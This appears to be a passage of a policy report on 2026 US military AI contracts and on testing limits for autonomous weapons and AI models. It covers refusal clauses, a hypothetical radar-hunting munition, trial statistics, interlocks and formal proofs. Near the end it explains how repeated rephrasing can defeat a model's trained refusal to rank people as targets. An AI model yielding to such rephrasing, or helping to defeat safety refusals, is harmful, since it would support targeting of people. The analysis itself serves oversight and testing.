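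OpenAI also says that the department's intelligence agencies will not use its services. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Fortune (2026). A limit that names agencies is easier to apply than one based on intentions, because it depends on who has an account, not why they ask a question. But this exclusion is not in the two sentences that OpenAI published, and The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that outsiders could not tell whether it was binding. The exclusion also wouldn't cover intelligence staff elsewhere in the department, such as those in a combatant command.

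### When the model refuses a lawful request

OpenAI's contract permits use of its model for all lawful purposes, and the company claims full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model. Tillipman asks which provision prevails if the safeguards block a lawful use, and the published clauses contain no answer.

thezvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design safeguards that deliberately refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. thezvi adds that this belief may be wrong. On that view, any limit stricter than the law has to be in the contract before a supplier can build it into the model. OpenAI's approach assumes the reverse, that its safeguards can be stricter than the contract and the Pentagon will respect them. The January memo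 favours models without such limits, but it is an instruction to Pentagon staff and binds OpenAI only as far as the contract adopts it.

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that refuse less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says that it rejected the language and that the final agreement omits it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

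Even OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but not of what OpenAI agreed to. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted the section's entire text.

### Which texts remain unpublished

No complete, unredacted text of any of these agreements was publicly known by early December 2026.

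- **Anthropic:** The government has released redacted paperwork for the 2025 agreement, but the exact wording of the two exclusions is not public. Neither are the full terms that the company rejected in February.
- **OpenAI:** The public has the company's extracts, the two sentences of the March amendment and a redacted copy of the February 27 document. The government blacked out that document's whole section on "System Oversight".
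- **Google and xAI:** The Intercept was still waiting in September for the government to hand over their agreements for classified networks. It found no oversight section in the documents it had for these companies, but that proves little about agreements it hadn't seen.
- **The companies in the May announcement:** Their contract wording is not public either.

Mulligan wrote in March that OpenAI was not obliged to share its contract language. Some secrecy is reasonable for work on classified networks, but publishing any definitions of "surveillance" or "human control" would reveal little about military operations. Without them, every reading of the OpenAI clauses is provisional. A definition elsewhere in the agreement could close the gaps that Carson found, and a clause on which terms take priority could settle whether the model may refuse a lawful request.

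### Clauses that limit the supplier

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for the opposite kind of clause, one that restricts the supplier to protect the government's use of the system. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

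The word "capability" makes this demanding, because a supplier could promise never to switch off a model and still fail the test if it kept the technical means to do so. The sentence is also ambiguous about approval. It can mean that a supplier may do any of these things with the government's approval, which is how the White House fact sheet presents the rule. It can also mean that approval matters only for modifications, and that a supplier must not have the power to disable a system at all. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes the milder view, that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own.

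Either version is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its February agreement. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, updates the classifiers that check how people use it, and says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Termination would prevent further use. If a stricter classifier blocked an officer's request, the officer might consider the system degraded. An agency could avoid the conflict by running an approved copy of the model on government computers, or by requiring the supplier to get approval before changing any safeguard. Both solutions would reduce the control that OpenAI cites as its best protection.

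The memorandum directs agencies but doesn't itself change signed contracts. To change those, agencies must negotiate new terms or use any rights they already have to modify the contracts. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

It also pressures suppliers to accept them. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors, so a model developer couldn't avoid it by selling through a firm like Palantir. An agency can grant a waiver of up to one year if it needs the supplier for national security, but must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

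The Council on Foreign Relations reads this as an order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Such companies are a likely target, given the dispute with Anthropic, but the text is vaguer. It doesn't define "repeatedly" or "pattern of conduct", and the policies it refers to range from rapid adoption to civil liberties. A company that openly negotiates one restriction before signing can fairly argue that it has shown no such pattern. That argument is much weaker for a company that switches off a working model during an operation, though even that might be a single incident.

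Those policies include a ban on using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The ban restates existing limits and, like OpenAI's original clause, does not rule out analyzing data that agencies may lawfully buy.

### Standard clauses in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, tried to write similar terms into a standard clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It also prohibited the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

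As an exception to the prohibition, GSA would not have required suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A supplier might have had to remove a filter that blocked lawful requests, but could apparently have kept a refusal the model had learned. The draft also let the two sides revise the licence and the rule on refusals for a particular order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power might have kept its restrictions.

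After industry objected, GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence in its June version, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final wording and does not mention the licence returning. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, and GSA still plans to take public comments on a permanent rule.

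The final clause lets the government run its own automated tests on a model and suspend its use at any time. The supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model perform worse. This requirement is milder than NSPM-11's because the supplier doesn't need approval for the change.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. A supplier's ban on a particular use might therefore still apply if nothing in the contract grants that use, but would not apply if the contract expressly allows every lawful purpose. Most of the criticism since October has instead concerned political bias. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to GSA's plan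 to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the group considers unclear.

The Pentagon's own deadline for standard "any lawful use" language passed on July 8. As of early December 2026, no standard clause was known to have been published. The department may have issued one internally or negotiated the wording contract by contract, but public records don't show which.

An October 20 Pentagon memo provides model language for solicitations and contracts, meant to ensure that language models are truthful and politically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Compliance with the underlying White House orders is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to its purchase. The templates include requests for documents about how suppliers' models behave. Harper mentions no terms on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

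## What makes a written limit testable?

A written limit is testable if two competent testers who watched the same trial would agree on whether the system had broken it. The standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is not testable because the testers could disagree about whether a commander's choices before launch were enough.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Under Pentagon policy, testers should get involved while officials are still writing the requirements, to make sure that the key technical ones are measurable, testable and achievable. According to the guidebook, testers have often had only minimal early involvement on traditional systems. Early involvement matters more for autonomous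 systems because engineers have to design in the means of testing them. For example, if a drone doesn't record when it received an abort command, testers can't tell from its logs how quickly it obeyed.

### Breaking up the phrase

Just Security lists factors that affect how much human judgment is appropriate, including the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. These factors are not yet requirements, but engineers can measure something about each. ICRC (2026) calls for treaty limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and geographic scope of an operation. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sets out three types of control for militaries to combine, one of which also restricts a weapon's use, including its types of target.

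One way to make a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment testable is to ask what people need in order to exercise judgment over a weapon that picks its own targets. The commander needs to know what it could attack, where, for how long and how many times. The operator needs enough time to stop it, and both need to know what it will do if the radio link fails. Each of these requirements can be written as a number or an action that testers can observe. Somebody still has to decide what is "appropriate", but they do so by choosing specific numbers, which an official has to sign and may later have to defend.

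### A hypothetical radar hunter

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition that searches for and attacks enemy air defences, as Israel's Harpy does. Under the army's hypothetical limits, the munition may attack only radar-carrying air defence vehicles, inside a 10-by-10-kilometre area, for 30 minutes, and it must abort within two seconds of a command. It selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it, so under US policy it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

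That description contains four limits, but a usable specification needs at least seven. The number of trials needed for each pass mark is a separate, statistical question.

| Limit | Measure | Pass mark | Test method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Attacks started on anything outside the approved list of vehicle types | At most 1 in 1,000 encounters with listed look-alikes | Fly with a dummy warhead over real vehicles, decoys and civilian lorries carrying antennas; add simulated encounters |
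| Area | Position of the munition and its impact point, tracked by the test range's own instruments | Never outside the box | Place attractive targets just beyond the boundary; broadcast false satellite signals |
| Duration | Time from entering the box until the fuze is permanently disarmed | 30 minutes at most | Present a valid target in the last few seconds |
| Number of engagements | Munitions launched per mission, since each can strike only once | Four at most | Try to launch a fifth |
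| Abort response | Time from the operator's command until the munition has disarmed and turned away | 2 seconds at most, with a working link | Send aborts at random moments, including during the final dive |
| Operator's time to decide | Time from showing the operator a target until the last moment when an abort still works | 15 seconds at least | Time trained operators under a realistic workload |
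| Lost link | Action after valid signals stop arriving | Disarm within 2 seconds and start no new attack | Jam the link in every phase of flight |

The original description left out the operator's time to decide. If the munition displays its target only three seconds before impact, a two-second abort leaves the operator one second to study the picture and decide. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 100 metres in those two seconds, so an abort command sent within 100 metres of the target may come too late.

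The two-second limit means little under jamming unless the munition aborts its attack when it loses contact. But an air defence unit could then stop attacks by jamming the drones, which it has every reason to do. The army might therefore prefer a munition that finishes its attack after losing contact. If it chooses one, it should stop describing the weapon as one that an operator can always call off.

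The area limit also needs a margin. If the munition's navigation could be wrong by up to 200 metres, the munition has to stay at least 200 metres inside each edge of the box. That leaves a square of 9.6 by 9.6 kilometres, or about 92 of the original 100 square kilometres.

The target class is the hardest limit to write. The specification has to state whether a lorry towing a radar counts as a target, how to exclude a mobile weather radar, and what the munition should do if the crew turns the radar off during its dive. A human pilot could settle many such cases without instructions. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes the general point that verification depends on precise, consistent and complete requirements, but that behaviour people find obviously reasonable is very difficult to specify.

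Engineers then divide each limit among the parts that have to meet it. For the abort, they might allow 0.8 seconds for the radio, 0.2 for the computer, and one second for the fuze and steering. If an abort takes three seconds in a trial, the records will show which part was late.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for requirements on parts that use machine learning to be well defined, complete and traceable to the requirements of the whole system. For example, a supplier might report that its image recogniser is 97% accurate. That figure is of little use until somebody shows how this accuracy helps the system meet the limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 encounters.

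### Checking the limits with logic

Developers of self-driving vehicles face a similar problem. Their equivalent of a weapon's operating envelope is the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates such a definition into formal logic. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checks the vehicle's current situation against the definition.

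The worked example is a parking assistant. It may operate if the parking area is longer than 12 metres and on a curve. It may not operate if the surface has a puddle or snow on it and the area is also on the road's shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. When tested on a 13-metre area that was on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder, the solver rejected it because it met the first condition but also matched the exclusion. Under these rules, snow alone doesn't rule out parking, which an instruction to avoid "snow and road shoulders" would have left uncertain.

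The rule for the radar hunter, leaving aside the number of launches and the operator's time to decide, would look like this:

*may attack = inside the box AND within 30 minutes AND link working AND no abort received AND target is on the approved list*

A solver can also look for contradictions before anyone builds the munition. Suppose another clause requires the munition to complete any attack it has started. If it begins a five-second dive two seconds before the deadline, it can't obey both clauses. The size of the problem doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against one definition with six variables and another with 1,000, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

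However, a solver can't check whether its inputs are true. If snow is misread as dry road in the camera image, the parking assistant will get the wrong answer even though its logic is correct. In the munition's rule, the first four conditions depend on a clock, a position and a radio signal, but the fifth depends on an AI recogniser, and the logic can't correct the recogniser's errors.

### Why a boundary is easier to verify than a person's legal status

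A test range can use its own instruments to track the munition's position and time its flight. The results don't depend on anyone's opinion, and testers know to look for problems close to the boundary and the deadline. This makes a violation easy to recognise, though the limits may still be hard to meet, especially if an enemy fakes satellite signals.

No instrument can measure whether someone is a combatant. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief during the theft if the thief is helping the enemy, but a thief who only wants to sell the weapons for personal gain remains protected. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Testers could stage such scenes with actors and ask lawyers to label them, but a system's good score would reveal little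 about how it would handle other scenes.

"Only when proportionate" is even harder to test, because some of the relevant facts are far from the target. If a radar vehicle is parked close to five civilians, a commander might judge the expected harm acceptable an hour before a major air raid that depends on destroying the radar, but the same harm could be excessive a day after the raid. The munition's sensors would detect the same thing both times, so testing the sensors and recogniser alone could not establish that the munition complies with this limit.

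Research on machine ethics and certification describes the difficulty of turning legal requirements into testable limits. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes software constraints as statements of what must not happen, and says that distinction and proportionality are fundamentally difficult to express in that form. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) says that someone must translate a legal requirement from ordinary language into formal language before it can be verified, and that verification may still be impossible.

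The choice of target class can avoid part of this problem. The ICRC counts military radars and tanks among the objects that are military targets by nature, so their legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. A civilian lorry carrying enemy soldiers is a target only while it is used that way. Limiting the munition to radar-carrying air defence vehicles therefore replaces most of the legal question with a recognition problem, and testers can score how reliably the munition recognises those vehicles.

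A limit on targets can be tested only if the list of targets stays fixed. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, proposes banning systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force. That rule also makes sense for testing, because a munition that could add vehicle types to its own list after its trials might use a list in combat that the trials hadn't covered.

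### How hard is a limit to undo?

Testers can confirm that a limit works on the day of the trial, but whether it still works a year later depends heavily on how engineers imposed it. The table ranks six methods, starting with the one that is usually hardest to undo.

| Method | Example | What an inspector can examine | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part or function is absent | The munition has no sensor that can detect people | Parts, wiring and installed code | A refit, or one update if only the software is missing |
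| Hardware interlock | A timer circuit cuts power to the fuze | The circuit, and how it behaves on a test bench | Physical work on every munition |
| Interlock in separate software | A small program on its own processor checks position, time and link before arming | The code, its version and its response to deliberate faults | One update to the interlock |
| Permission setting | A menu option requires an operator's approval | The current setting, the change log and the list of people who can change it | One authorised user, within seconds |
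| Trained refusal | A language model declines to rank people as targets | Its answers to a sample of requests | A retrained or replacement model, and sometimes just a reworded request |
| Doctrine alone | A manual forbids autonomous mode | The text and the training records | One order |

The ranking is not strict. Removing a trained refusal can take more work than changing a setting. The refusal still ranks lower because it can fail even when nobody has changed anything, and because an inspector can't open the model and read the rule. A missing software function is strong protection only if somebody controls the updates.

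Unlike a limit inside the AI model, a separate interlock can use a program short enough for inspectors to examine thoroughly, and updating the image recogniser does not change that program. The Pentagon guidebook recommends "code isolation", which means separating critical from noncritical software. *Safety Case Templates* notes that conventional components may have to compensate for weak assurance in the learned ones. For example, if the recogniser sometimes confuses radar vehicles with civilian lorries, a boundary interlock can keep the munition over an area where there are no such lorries.

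*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that planners write programmable clauses into a mission plan and that an interlock apply them before the system acts, using hardware if the system is physical. For some types of engagement, several officers would each have a separately administered interlock, and the system could use force only if all of them allowed it, so no single officer could lift the limit. This is only a proposed design, and the paper leaves the details for lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

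Simple hardware can enforce only limits on things it can sense, such as elapsed time or the presence of a signal, and a timer circuit cannot recognise a combatant. The strongest methods therefore work mainly for limits that are already the easiest to test, while the hardest legal limits depend on the model's training or the commander's orders.

A timer fixed in hardware at 30 minutes also prevents a commander from searching for 40, even with a good reason. The army could instead set a hardware maximum of 60 minutes and let commanders choose a shorter time in software. Inspectors should then treat 60 minutes as the munition's ceiling, because a single order could raise any lower setting.

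A general-purpose model in a data centre has no physical part, such as a fuze, that can be disarmed, so its strongest limit is usually the lack of a connection to weapons. The model can write a report, but it has no account or software tool that can send orders to a weapon. If the military connects it, a gateway program can reject any strike order that lacks an officer's digital signature. Inspectors can test either arrangement without understanding how the model works. The Pentagon guidebook doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, and refers readers to a companion volume for the testing of AI itself.

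Neither arrangement prevents an officer from signing whatever the model suggests. An officer who approves 50 targets in five minutes spends an average of six seconds on each. A requirement could set a minimum of one minute per target, and the system's log would show whether the officer complied, but not whether the officer spent that minute thinking about the target.

### The objection that numbers miss the judgment

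The one-minute rule is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the law or policy is meant to ensure. A system may satisfy every proxy and still do something unlawful. The hypothetical munition could find a genuine radar vehicle inside its box after 20 minutes, with a working link and no abort from the operator, and destroy it beside a crowded clinic while meeting every requirement in the specification.

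The ICRC offers good support for this objection. It argues that the legal definitions of combatants and military targets require judgments about context and values, and are hard to reduce entirely to a formula. It also argues that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages can't replace control while the weapon is in use. On that view, people must still pay attention during a battle, even if a careful specification was written years earlier.

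The limits make human judgment possible without replacing it, because they keep the munition within the situation its commander assessed. The ICRC itself thinks people can judge every potential strike in advance only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Before sending the munition into the box for half an hour, a commander can check recent reconnaissance, which may show three radar vehicles there, all in open country. Without the box and the timer, the munition might find a fourth vehicle in a village the next day, a situation the commander had no chance to consider.

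States have accepted measurable proxies before. To avoid "indiscriminate area effects", the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. A weapon with nine submunitions can still kill civilians, and its user must still obey the rest of the law. But anyone can count submunitions, whereas states could argue indefinitely about whether a weapon's effects were too indiscriminate.

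The reply is convincing for a small area that the commander can observe. It is much weaker in a city, where a bus could arrive beside the radar vehicle within a minute. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. That condition is harder to test than a boundary, because it depends on where people are when the weapon is used.

Lawyers also disagree about how much human judgment the law requires. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that no current rule requires human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. Even if that is right, each attack must still meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, so an army has good reason to record who assessed the area and when.

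The buyer can also write part of the commander's duty into the specification. The control software could block the launch until a named commander has entered the boundary, the time limit and the time of the latest check for civilians, and could reject any check more than 20 minutes old. Testers can verify that the software blocks the launch in these cases, but the quality of the check remains the commander's responsibility.

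## Can testing show that a system stays within its limit?

The hypothetical radar-hunting munition is allowed to attack the wrong vehicle at most once in 1,000 encounters with look-alikes, such as civilian lorries carrying antennas. Testers can fly it over such lorries with a dummy warhead and count its mistakes. The munition fails if it makes several in the first hundred flights, but if it makes none, testers have to decide how many more flights they need before they can accept the supplier's claim that it meets the limit.

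### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the munition has a probability *p* of breaching its limit in any one encounter. If the encounters are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a breach with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want enough trials that a munition with an unacceptable breach rate would rarely pass by luck. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, they need:

*(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)*

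For a rate of 1 in 1,000, *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 2,995. After that many encounters without a breach, testers can state with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below 1 in 1,000. The remaining 5% is the chance that a munition whose breach rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 would also complete the test without a breach. Dividing three by the rate gives a quick approximation of *n*, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3.

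| Breach rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one is a breach | Time for the clean trials at 20 a day | Breaches to expect in 10,000 encounters at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 15 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5 months | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | About 474,400 | 41 years | 0.1 |

A limit that is 100 times stricter takes 100 times as many trials. A busy test range could rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 within half a year, but it could not rule out 1 in 100,000 before the munition became obsolete.

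If one of the 2,995 encounters ends in a wrong attack, the testers can rule out only rates above about 1 in 630. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, they then need 4,742 encounters in total with no second breach. They should decide before the trials start how many encounters to run and how many breaches to allow. If they plan for 2,995 and extend the trials only when something goes wrong, a munition with a true wrong-attack rate of 1 in 1,000 gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

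Good products will often fail under this rule too. A munition with a true breach rate of 1 in 2,000, half the army's limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a breach. For a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 28,000. A contract that makes payment depend on zero breaches therefore in effect requires a much lower breach rate than its stated limit, and bidders will probably charge more for that.

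A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also sound stricter than it is. If 10,000 munitions are launched and each meets one look-alike, it allows about ten wrong attacks. If each meets 20 look-alikes and no real radar, the expected number is almost 200. The official who signs the requirement should see these totals for the quantity the army plans to buy.

### Why these numbers are optimistic

The formula assumes that every trial is an independent sample of the conditions in a real war. If testers fly 100 passes over each of 30 lorries, they have 3,000 encounters but only 30 vehicles. Suppose that one lorry in 200 in the war zone has a type of antenna mast that the recogniser always mistakes for a radar. There is an 86% chance that none of the 30 test lorries has that mast. The munition would then pass with a perfect record, even though its breach rate in the war would be at least 1 in 200, five times the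 limit.

The Pentagon's main rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure performance in the same way. The testers also keep an independent set that the developers never see, which stops a supplier from tuning its model to the test. This set shares no examples with the others and includes some that are unlike anything in the training data. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the real operating environment. Each programme decides how much testing to do based on its assessment of its risks.

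Testing the recogniser alone is not enough. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module's performance may not correlate directly with the system's performance in operation. One reason is that engineers often compress a model to fit a weapon's small onboard computer, and the compressed version may make different mistakes. The manual requires testers to consider this and to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users. For the munition, that includes checking whether ordinary operators notice when it is about to do something unexpected and send the abort in time.

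A deeper problem is that the formula treats *p* as a fixed property of the munition, like the bias of a coin, when an enemy can change it. An air defence unit could put cheap radar transmitters on civilian lorries, or study a captured munition to find a paint pattern that confuses it. The breach rate could then rise suddenly, however many trials had passed without a breach. The manual therefore requires survivability and lethality trials to include attempts to deceive the AI and corrupt its data. According to Arms Control Today, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would go further and make the Pentagon's operational test director responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries".

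A trial against a clever opponent can show that particular people, with particular tools and a certain amount of time, failed to cause a breach. It doesn't produce a breach rate, but the result is still useful evidence if the test plan makes the opponent strong enough. The army could specify, for example, that five specialists get a working copy of the recogniser and four weeks to fool it.

### What simulation adds

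A simulator could run hundreds of thousands of encounters without using any munitions, including some that no test range would allow, such as a dive towards a lorry in a crowded street. Under the Pentagon manual, programmes should combine live trials with simulation so that testers can safely explore rare conditions and find where a system fails. But 299,572 simulated runs without a breach show only that the breach rate in the simulator is below 1 in 100,000.

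The simulation therefore needs checks of its own. Under Pentagon rules, engineers first verify that the program correctly implements the model its designers intended. They then validate the model by checking that it matches reality closely enough for the planned use. Finally, an official accredits the simulation, which means accepting it for that use. The manual says these checks should focus on how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment.

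For the munition, testers could use the simulator to predict the results of 200 live encounters, then fly them and compare. It would be better to compare something that varies on every flight, such as the distance at which the recogniser identifies a vehicle, than to compare only the number of breaches. If the simulator and the live trials both produced no breaches, testers would still know little about whether the simulator reproduces rare mistakes.

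Simulation is probably most useful for choosing which conditions to test in live trials. Suppose it shows wrong attacks only on lorries seen from behind at dusk, which make up 1% of encounters. If breaches never happen in other conditions, a rate below 1 in 10 in that situation means a rate below 1 in 1,000 overall. Testers can show that with 29 clean trials in that situation instead of 2,995 across all encounters. However, the simulator might have missed mistakes in other conditions, and the 1% figure would no longer hold if commanders launched most of their munitions at dusk.

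Experience with AI-flown aircraft supports some caution. In December 2022, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force let AI programs that had learned air combat in simulation fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. DARPA reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023 the aircraft was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights.

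This was an impressive demonstration, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. DARPA counted 21 test flights, and even if all of them had been free of safety problems, the zero-failure rule would only exclude a failure rate above 13% per flight. The flights also didn't repeatedly test the same system, because the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the tests. The tests depended on people who could take over if the AI did something dangerous, since nobody had shown that its failure rate was low.

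### Proving the interlock instead of testing the whole model

Engineers can build a similar safeguard into a weapon by putting a small separate program, the interlock, between the image recogniser and the fuze. They formally verify the interlock but not the recogniser. To do this, they state a property in mathematical language and prove that the interlock has it for every input the proof covers. A proof checker, which is also a program, then confirms each step.

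The munition's arming rule has five yes-or-no conditions, covering position, time, link, abort signal and target. Engineers can check all 32 combinations of these conditions to confirm that only the permitted one allows the fuze to arm. The real program is more complicated because it must also handle clocks, faults and the order of events, but it can still be small enough for a complete proof.

No such check is possible for the recogniser. Even for a modest black-and-white image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits. Researchers can prove some limited properties of neural networks, such as that a small change in brightness won't alter a particular answer. But to prove that a network never mistakes a lorry for a radar vehicle, they would need a mathematical definition of what a lorry looks like, which nobody has.

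A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it operates and steps in if the system is about to break a rule. F-16 fighters have had one since 2014. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system works without any information about why a pilot, or an AI program, is flying towards the ground.

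The munition's monitor would do the same near the edge of the box. It would need to act early enough for the munition to turn, so the proof has to include an assumption about how tightly the munition can turn at full speed in a strong wind. Testers can check that assumption in flight, which is much easier than testing everything the AI might do because they know which measurement matters.

### AI has made proofs much cheaper

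Until recently, the main objection to formal proof was the amount of expert labor it required. Verifying seL4, a small and highly trusted operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. That objection is now much weaker. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

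The proof checker checks all of those lines, so nobody has to read them. An army could likewise run the checker on an interlock's proof without having to trust the supplier or the AI model that wrote the proof. The project also proved properties of compiled code, the form in which software runs on a chip. Without such proofs, a fault in the compiler, the tool that translates the source code, could mean that what was proved about a weapon's source code doesn't hold for the code it runs.

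Anthropic's proofs typically show that, for any input up to a set size, test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, such as reading data outside their assigned space. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove this. The proofs don't establish that a library gives the right answers, though the word "verified" might suggest it. An interlock with the same guarantee would resist some kinds of hacking but could still arm the fuze outside the box, so the army also needs a proof of the arming rule itself.

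The main difficulty has therefore become wording the property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but it is hard to dispute. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a Claude model to translate some software into formal language and received 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, they write, but finding them doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

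### What a proof leaves out

A proof about the interlock assumes that the interlock receives correct information. If an enemy fakes satellite signals and shifts the munition's apparent position by five kilometres, the interlock may arm the fuze over a village. The proof is still valid, because the reported position was inside the box. The F-16's collision system has the same weakness, since it depends on an accurate map and position. The proof also doesn't cover a chip that overheats and gives a wrong result, or a wire that lets current reach the fuze by another route.

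The most important gap is target recognition, because a proof about the interlock doesn't show that the recogniser identifies targets correctly. If a contract calls the munition "formally verified" without saying which property was proved, a commander may think the whole weapon has been proved safe.

Proof and testing work best on different parts of the specification. If the army has a proof that the software follows the rules on area, time and aborts, it can run fewer live trials of the software's logic and test the sensors, the radio and the wiring instead. It can then use most of its flights to test recognition, which it can only check by counting mistakes.

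Requiring two different sensors to agree also reduces the number of trials. Suppose the munition may attack only if its camera sees a radar vehicle and a separate receiver detects the right kind of radar signal. If the camera errs less than once in 1,000 encounters, the receiver errs less than once in 100, and their errors are independent, both will err in the same encounter less than once in 100,000. Testing them separately takes 2,995 error-free trials for the camera and 299 for the receiver, instead of 299,572 for the combined system. Confidence in the combined error rate is then at least 90%, instead of 95%.

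This shortcut works only if the camera's errors and the receiver's errors are independent. A civilian lorry carrying a weather radar might fool both sensors at once, and if such lorries cause most of the errors, adding the receiver helps very little. Testers should therefore look for objects that fool both. Even then, proving that the errors are independent would take about as many trials as the shortcut saves.

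### Testing a general-purpose model

If the limit on a general-purpose model is a gateway that blocks any strike order that lacks an officer's digital signature, engineers can prove that the limit holds much as they would for the munition's interlock. Testing is much harder if the limit depends on how the model itself behaves, because users can ask for almost anything in any words.

Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests to rank people as targets, but wrongly complies with one request in 1,000. A user can keep rephrasing the request. If the attempts are independent, the user has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 2,995. An automated program could make that many attempts in an afternoon. The same failure rate might be acceptable for a munition's encounters, but it makes a refusal close to useless against someone trying to get around it, unless the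 system also limits or reports repeated attempts.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is even harder. If testers ask a model to plan a strike from raw sensor data and it fails, they have learned only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. A user who has better software or trains the model further on military examples might succeed. Although a success would show that the model has the ability, a failure mostly shows that any success would take more effort than the testers made.

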